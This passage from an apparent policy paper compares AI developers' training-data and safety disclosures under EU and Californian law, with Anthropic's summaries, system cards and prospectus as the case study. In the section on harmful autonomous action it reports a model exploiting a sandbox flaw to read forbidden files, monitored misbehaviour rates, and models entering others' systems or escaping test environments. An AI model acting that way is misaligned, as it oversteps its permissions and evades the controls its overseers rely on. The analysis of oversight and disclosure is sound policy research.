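A better rule would require a developer to notify any organisation whose systems its models enter without permission, within days of finding out, whatever kind of data they reach. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 would cover nearly the same kinds of incident, since non-public files are probably confidential information. But a report to California would not necessarily reach the Australian government. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in their study of SB 53, expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Under that standard, Australia might still not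 have heard about the Medicare portal incident, because the harm appears to have been minor.

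## One developer's documents compared, and other explanations for the gaps

Comparing what a single company writes under different laws is one way to test whether the legal basis affects disclosure. Anthropic is a good choice because it has published an EU summary of training data, a training data description under AB 2013, system cards that can include the risk summaries SB 53 requires, and a prospectus.

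These documents don't all describe the same model. The EU summary compared here is for Claude Opus 5, the system cards are mostly for the related models Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and the prospectus covers the whole business. A difference between models could explain why two documents give different figures, but not why a subject is missing from a form that has no question about it.

### Customers' conversations

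In the EU summary, Anthropic answered yes to the question about training on users' data. It may use chats and coding sessions if a user sends feedback, such as with the thumbs-up button, or "otherwise chooses to allow us to use their data". Anthropic did not list the services the data came from, and AI Accountability Lab gave the summary's user data section 45% for transparency. The template has no question about how many conversations a developer used, and Anthropic did not give a number.

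None of AB 2013's twelve topics specifically covers conversations, so a developer could probably comply by listing "users" among its sources and confirming that the data includes personal information. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured than OpenAI's, which goes through the twelve topics briefly.

System cards often describe training data too. The Claude 4 card from May 2025, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data from users who "have opted in". Later that year, Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up about new terms, with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a switch that allowed training on their chats. The switch was on by default. Under the EU summary's wording, someone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch counts as having chosen to allow training.

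Data protection lawyers would look closely at the word "chooses". The EU Court of Justice held in *Planet49*, a 2019 case about cookies, that a box ticked in advance does not amount to consent. A developer that relies on legitimate interest does not need consent, so the switch may be lawful, but "chooses" still describes it too favorably.

Whether Anthropic can train on a conversation also depends on the customer. Under its terms for American schools, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". A teacher's conversations at work may therefore be off limits for training even though the same teacher's conversations at home are not. The EU summary refers only generally to Anthropic's contracts in such cases, so readers can't tell how many customers have this protection. Anthropic has a separate notice for people who never signed up but whose personal data it may process, such as a friend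 a user mentions.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began to keep all inputs and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days. Outlook Respawn reports that the company uses them for safety monitoring and to improve classifiers, but not for model training. Classifiers are also models, and improving them usually means training them, so "model training" here seems to mean only training Claude. The EU summary need not mention the use of this data to improve classifiers, because it covers only content used to train the general-purpose model.

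The retention policy matters to investors mainly because customers dislike it. Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 and notes that the prospectus discusses it on page 49. In November Anthropic relented and let business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). A safety researcher would want to know how well the company can still monitor those conversations.

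### Harmful autonomous action

The EU summary has no field for the danger that a model might act harmfully on its own, and AB 2013 has no topic for it. Anthropic discusses it in both its system cards and its prospectus, but in very different terms.

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single stretches of model output). It says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. The monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and no long-term deception. In testing, however, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated this low severity.

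An evaluator can use such a figure to estimate how many unwanted actions occur. If the model produced 10 million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean about 1,000 unwanted actions daily. However, the figure covers only the completions that Anthropic monitored and the behaviour that its monitors detected.

The prospectus warnings about autonomous action are broader and give no rate. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". Mills also reports a warning that autonomous work could proceed too fast for human reviewers to follow. In the system card for Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic calls the alignment risk "very low". Anthropic originally wrote "low" in the card's executive summary, then corrected it to match the main text.

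| Document | Customers' conversations | Harmful autonomous action |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary (Opus 5) | Used if a user gives feedback or allows it | No field |
| AB 2013 description | The law asks about sources and personal information | No topic |
| System cards | From users who "have opted in" (Claude 4) | Under 0.01% of monitored completions (Mythos 5.1) |
| Prospectus | Retention of Fable users' data | Harm "at scale", and four models' past break-ins |

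"Very low" risk and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" can both be honest descriptions, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers advanced AI in general, including models that don't exist yet. But someone who read only the card would be far less worried than someone who read only the prospectus. At least one of them must be wrong about the overall danger, and no independent measure shows which.

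Secrecy and security cannot explain why the prospectus warnings omit a misbehaviour rate, since Anthropic publishes such rates elsewhere. A better explanation is that a prospectus is meant to show investors what could cost the company money, and they can learn little about that from a rate of 0.01%. Anthropic may also have left the rate out for fear of lawsuits, because shareholders can sue more easily over a wrong number in a prospectus than over a vague warning.

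The evidence on conversations points more towards company policy. Anthropic gave no amount for them in the EU summary or in the passage of the Claude 4 card that describes its data sources. The EU template didn't call for one, but Anthropic could choose what to put in the card.

### One template, many developers

The legal basis cannot fully explain the gaps in disclosure, because grades also vary among developers using the same EU template. Small open projects such as Pleias and Apertus earn As, while the largest developers mostly get Cs and Ds.

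The grades also barely vary within some companies. On AI Accountability Lab's list, all six graded OpenAI summaries have a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight all have a D+ for usefulness, and seven have a C for transparency. Each company probably settled on its answers once and reused them, as one would expect if company policy determined how much to disclose.

Neither a developer's size nor its openness fully explains the differences. NVIDIA, one of the world's largest companies, got a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, yet its summary for V4 got a D+ on both scales. The best summaries tend to come from projects that also publish their data or build it from sources they can safely name. Those projects would probably have disclosed nearly as much without the law.

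The law still determines what the template requires. European Commission officials describe the template as a "common minimal baseline", so a developer may add more information, but even an excellent summary does not have to mention how the model behaves when unsupervised.

### Disclosure before the new laws

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much developers disclosed when few laws required it. Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025, when neither AB 2013 nor SB 53 was in force and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had just begun.

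The index has 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory answer. They cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Twelve concern how the developer acquired its data. Developers are asked to list the top five sources for each method, such as crawling or licensing, which is similar to the EU template's question about crawled sites. Anthropic used the same passage about users who "have opted in" to earn the point for naming its acquisition methods.

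The researchers approached 23 companies and scored 13, which fell into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies disclosed more about their tests than about training data or computing power, but they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

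The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because the method changed, and then fell in 2025. In 2024 the researchers required companies to submit reports, and those companies disclosed new facts on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers had to compile the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Part of the fall may therefore reflect weaker cooperation, though this would not explain Meta's drop, since Meta was not among the six.

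Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored well above the rest, perhaps because a bank or hospital can insist on answers before it signs a contract. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. This may explain why large rivals disclose similar amounts even where no law requires them to.

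Future researchers can use the index as a baseline. The new laws cover the sources of training data, but these public summaries do not cover the energy used in training. If a later edition showed higher scores on data sources but not on energy, that would be good evidence that the laws' subject matter affects disclosure. If both scores rose equally, a general change in companies' attitudes would be a more likely explanation.

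### Testing the rival explanations

Trade secrecy is the reason companies give most often. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains that the EU template takes account of trade secrets, whereas Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the Californian law has no provision to protect them. The largest developers wrote vaguely under both, so formal protection seems to make little difference to what they publish. Secrecy probably explains why nobody publishes an exact mix of training data, but it poorly explains why Anthropic didn't list the services that supplied its user data, because competitors can already see which services it offers.

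Fear of lawsuits could well explain the missing domain names. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended its use of training data as fair use in its prospectus and warned investors about copyright liability. Investors could sue if Anthropic left out that risk, whereas the list of sites, which it did not disclose, could help authors sue.

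The section scores for the Opus 5 summary fit this explanation less well. If Anthropic were mainly worried about copyright claims, its answers about crawled data should be the vaguest, but that section scored 65% for transparency, compared with 36% for public datasets and 35% for private ones. The comparison is imperfect because some of the crawling questions, such as the crawler's name, are easy and harmless to answer. Still, the summary is vague about much more than the facts a copyright lawyer would want.

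Weak enforcement is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gaps. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, and Anthropic appears to have taken little care over its document. The commentary *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that the PDF still had "[DRAFT]" in its title and that the detection tool Pangram classed all of the text as AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, and a model can write an accurate document, but Anthropic's bankers would be very unlikely to let a prospectus go out marked as a draft.

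EU enforcement has so far done more to get summaries published than to improve them. Companies published summaries as fines approached but still left out the sites they had crawled. The AI Office had not yet fined anyone for this, so developers may be waiting to see how much it will insist on. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5, which the lab is still grading, could be an early sign of whether the Office's questions have changed the company's answers.

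Industry influence is only partly a rival explanation to the legal basis, because it works through the law, as it did with SB 53. A template can also be narrow because its drafters never thought of a question. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would compare successive drafts with companies' comments on them. If a question about dangerous data disappeared after developers objected, influence would be the likely reason. If no draft ever included such a question, the law's purpose would be a better explanation.

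Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the exact rules a filter uses to detect requests about pathogens. It explains much less of what is missing from Anthropic's documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use, which Simula says is common in the industry. Publishing how the company scored an ordinary coding test would not help an attacker much.

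| Explanation | Evidence that would support it over the legal basis |
|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | Developers disclose much more about old models that have lost their commercial value |
| Fear of lawsuits | Developers name a source once they have settled with its owner |
| Weak enforcement | Answers to the same questions improve after the first fine |
| Industry influence | Drafters remove a safety question after companies object to it |
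| Security | Developers give vetted evaluators the details they withhold from the public |

A regulator could distinguish between several of these explanations by asking developers for the missing facts in confidence. A developer worried about attackers or competitors should be fairly willing to answer a regulator it trusts. One worried about lawsuits would still hesitate, because a court might later order it to hand over the same document. The EU's model reports already provide such a test, but only the AI Office can see the results. The office could publish how many developers answered each question fully and keep the answers confidential.

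Evidence that the legal basis itself affects disclosure would be a fact that a developer discloses once a law requires it but omits elsewhere, even though it is no longer secret. Among Anthropic's documents, the misbehaviour rates come closest to this. OpenAI's answers to the Garante about GPT-4's training data are another example, though the questions came with a threat of fines.

### Three disclosure fallacies

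*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, published in January 2026, gives a different explanation for why training data disclosures disappoint. It describes three gaps between the aims of disclosure laws and their results.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information the law requires. For example, a woman may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her blog. She can learn from a summary that the data includes blogs, but to check for her own she needs what the researchers call membership access, which would let her submit a document and learn whether the dataset contains it. Other goals would require a sample of the data, or all of it. AB 2013 and the EU template mostly require descriptions, which give readers a general idea of the data but don't let them check for a particular document.

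The enforcement gap is the difference between what a disclosure duty requires and what anyone can check. A model may have learned from a book without ever reproducing it, so testing the model cannot reliably show that a developer left the book off its list. Finding an omitted source is harder than checking that a listed one is genuine, because the investigator doesn't know what to look for. Questioning a chatbot would not reveal whether the people in its training data consented, or how much the workers who labelled the data earned.

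The third gap, which the researchers call both the impact gap and the outcome gap, is between disclosure and any change in what developers do. A developer can publish an accurate list of its sources and keep using them as before. Readers may not understand the list, or may have no other product to choose.

The specification gap resembles the narrowing that the legal basis causes, but differs from it. A law has a specification gap if it fails to serve its own goal, while a law that fully serves its goal can still be useless for another. An EU summary that listed every copyrighted work, with an inspector to check it and a payment to each author, would close all three gaps for rightsholders, but the biosecurity researcher would still not know how the developer decided which virology papers were too dangerous to include.

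Membership access would help that researcher more than any existing summary, since a few hundred queries about known virology papers could show whether the developer had removed them. This access would also need limits, because someone planning an attack could use the same queries to find out which dangerous papers a model was trained on.

### The case for narrow duties

One advantage of a narrow duty is that it costs less to meet. If the EU summary also required tests for biological weapons risk, a small open-source project with a modest language model would have to hire specialists to report on a danger that its model almost certainly does not pose. Its own staff can fill in a form about training data.

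A clear purpose also helps a law survive in court, as AB 2013 has so far, because a company's lawyers can challenge any question that does not serve that purpose.

A narrow inquiry also protects companies from officials who look for secrets without a definite suspicion. In 2011 European Commission inspectors searched Deutsche Bahn's offices over the supply of electricity to trains. The Commission had told them beforehand about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary, and they found documents relevant to it. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that this breached the company's rights of defence and annulled the later inspection decisions based on what they had found. As a similar safeguard, the AI Act requires the Commission to state the purpose and legal basis of each formal request for information.

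These arguments are persuasive against adding virology questions to a copyright form, but much weaker against a separate safety duty, which can be just as narrow. A law that required only the largest developers to report how often their agents escape from test environments would have one purpose, use a short form and apply to few companies. For safety researchers, the lack of any duty covering some subjects is a bigger problem than the narrowness of each existing duty.

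Narrow duties also scatter related disclosures across several documents, a drawback their defenders tend to overlook. Anthropic has to explain its use of customers' data separately to rightsholders, consumers and the people the data describe. A reader who wants a full account must find all these documents and notice where the wording differs.

### What regulators may tell one another

If each regulator learns only some of the information, they might combine what they know. The AI Office can do some of this alone, because it enforces the duty to publish training data summaries and also receives the confidential model reports. If a developer told the public that it filtered for "safety", the Office could check whether the developer's model report describes the filter more fully.

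Sharing between authorities is harder. SB 53 lets California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list other states or foreign governments as recipients. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if they have agreed to protect it.

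In the United States, the FTC can give confidential material to federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. A state suing OpenAI for deception could therefore ask to see what the company told the FTC about its companion chatbots. An office that studies AI risks but has no enforcement role might not qualify, and an independent researcher would not.

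The purpose for which information was collected also limits how authorities can share and use it. In 1992 the EU Court of Justice considered whether Spain's competition authority could use information that banks had given the European Commission for an investigation under EU law. The Court held that the authority could not use the information as evidence in a national case. But the authority did not have to suffer "acute amnesia", and could treat what it had learned as a reason to open its own investigation. The EU has since relaxed this rule for competition authorities.

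The Spanish compromise would suit AI incidents fairly well. A regulator that learned of an escaped agent from a confidential report could tell its counterpart in an affected country to start asking questions, without handing over the report. Developers would still have some reason to write less frankly, because a tip can lead to a fine. That drawback seems acceptable if the alternative is a government not knowing that someone has entered its systems.

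Legal permission to share information does not ensure that it reaches the right official. A copyright specialist who reads that Anthropic may train on employees' use of "internal-only model versions" has no particular reason to tell a colleague who works on loss of control. Regulators would need to tell one another in advance what they are looking for.

The FTC does not usually announce its investigations, but Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that the agency had an open inquiry into the company, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Any other regulator could therefore learn of the inquiry from a document meant for shareholders.
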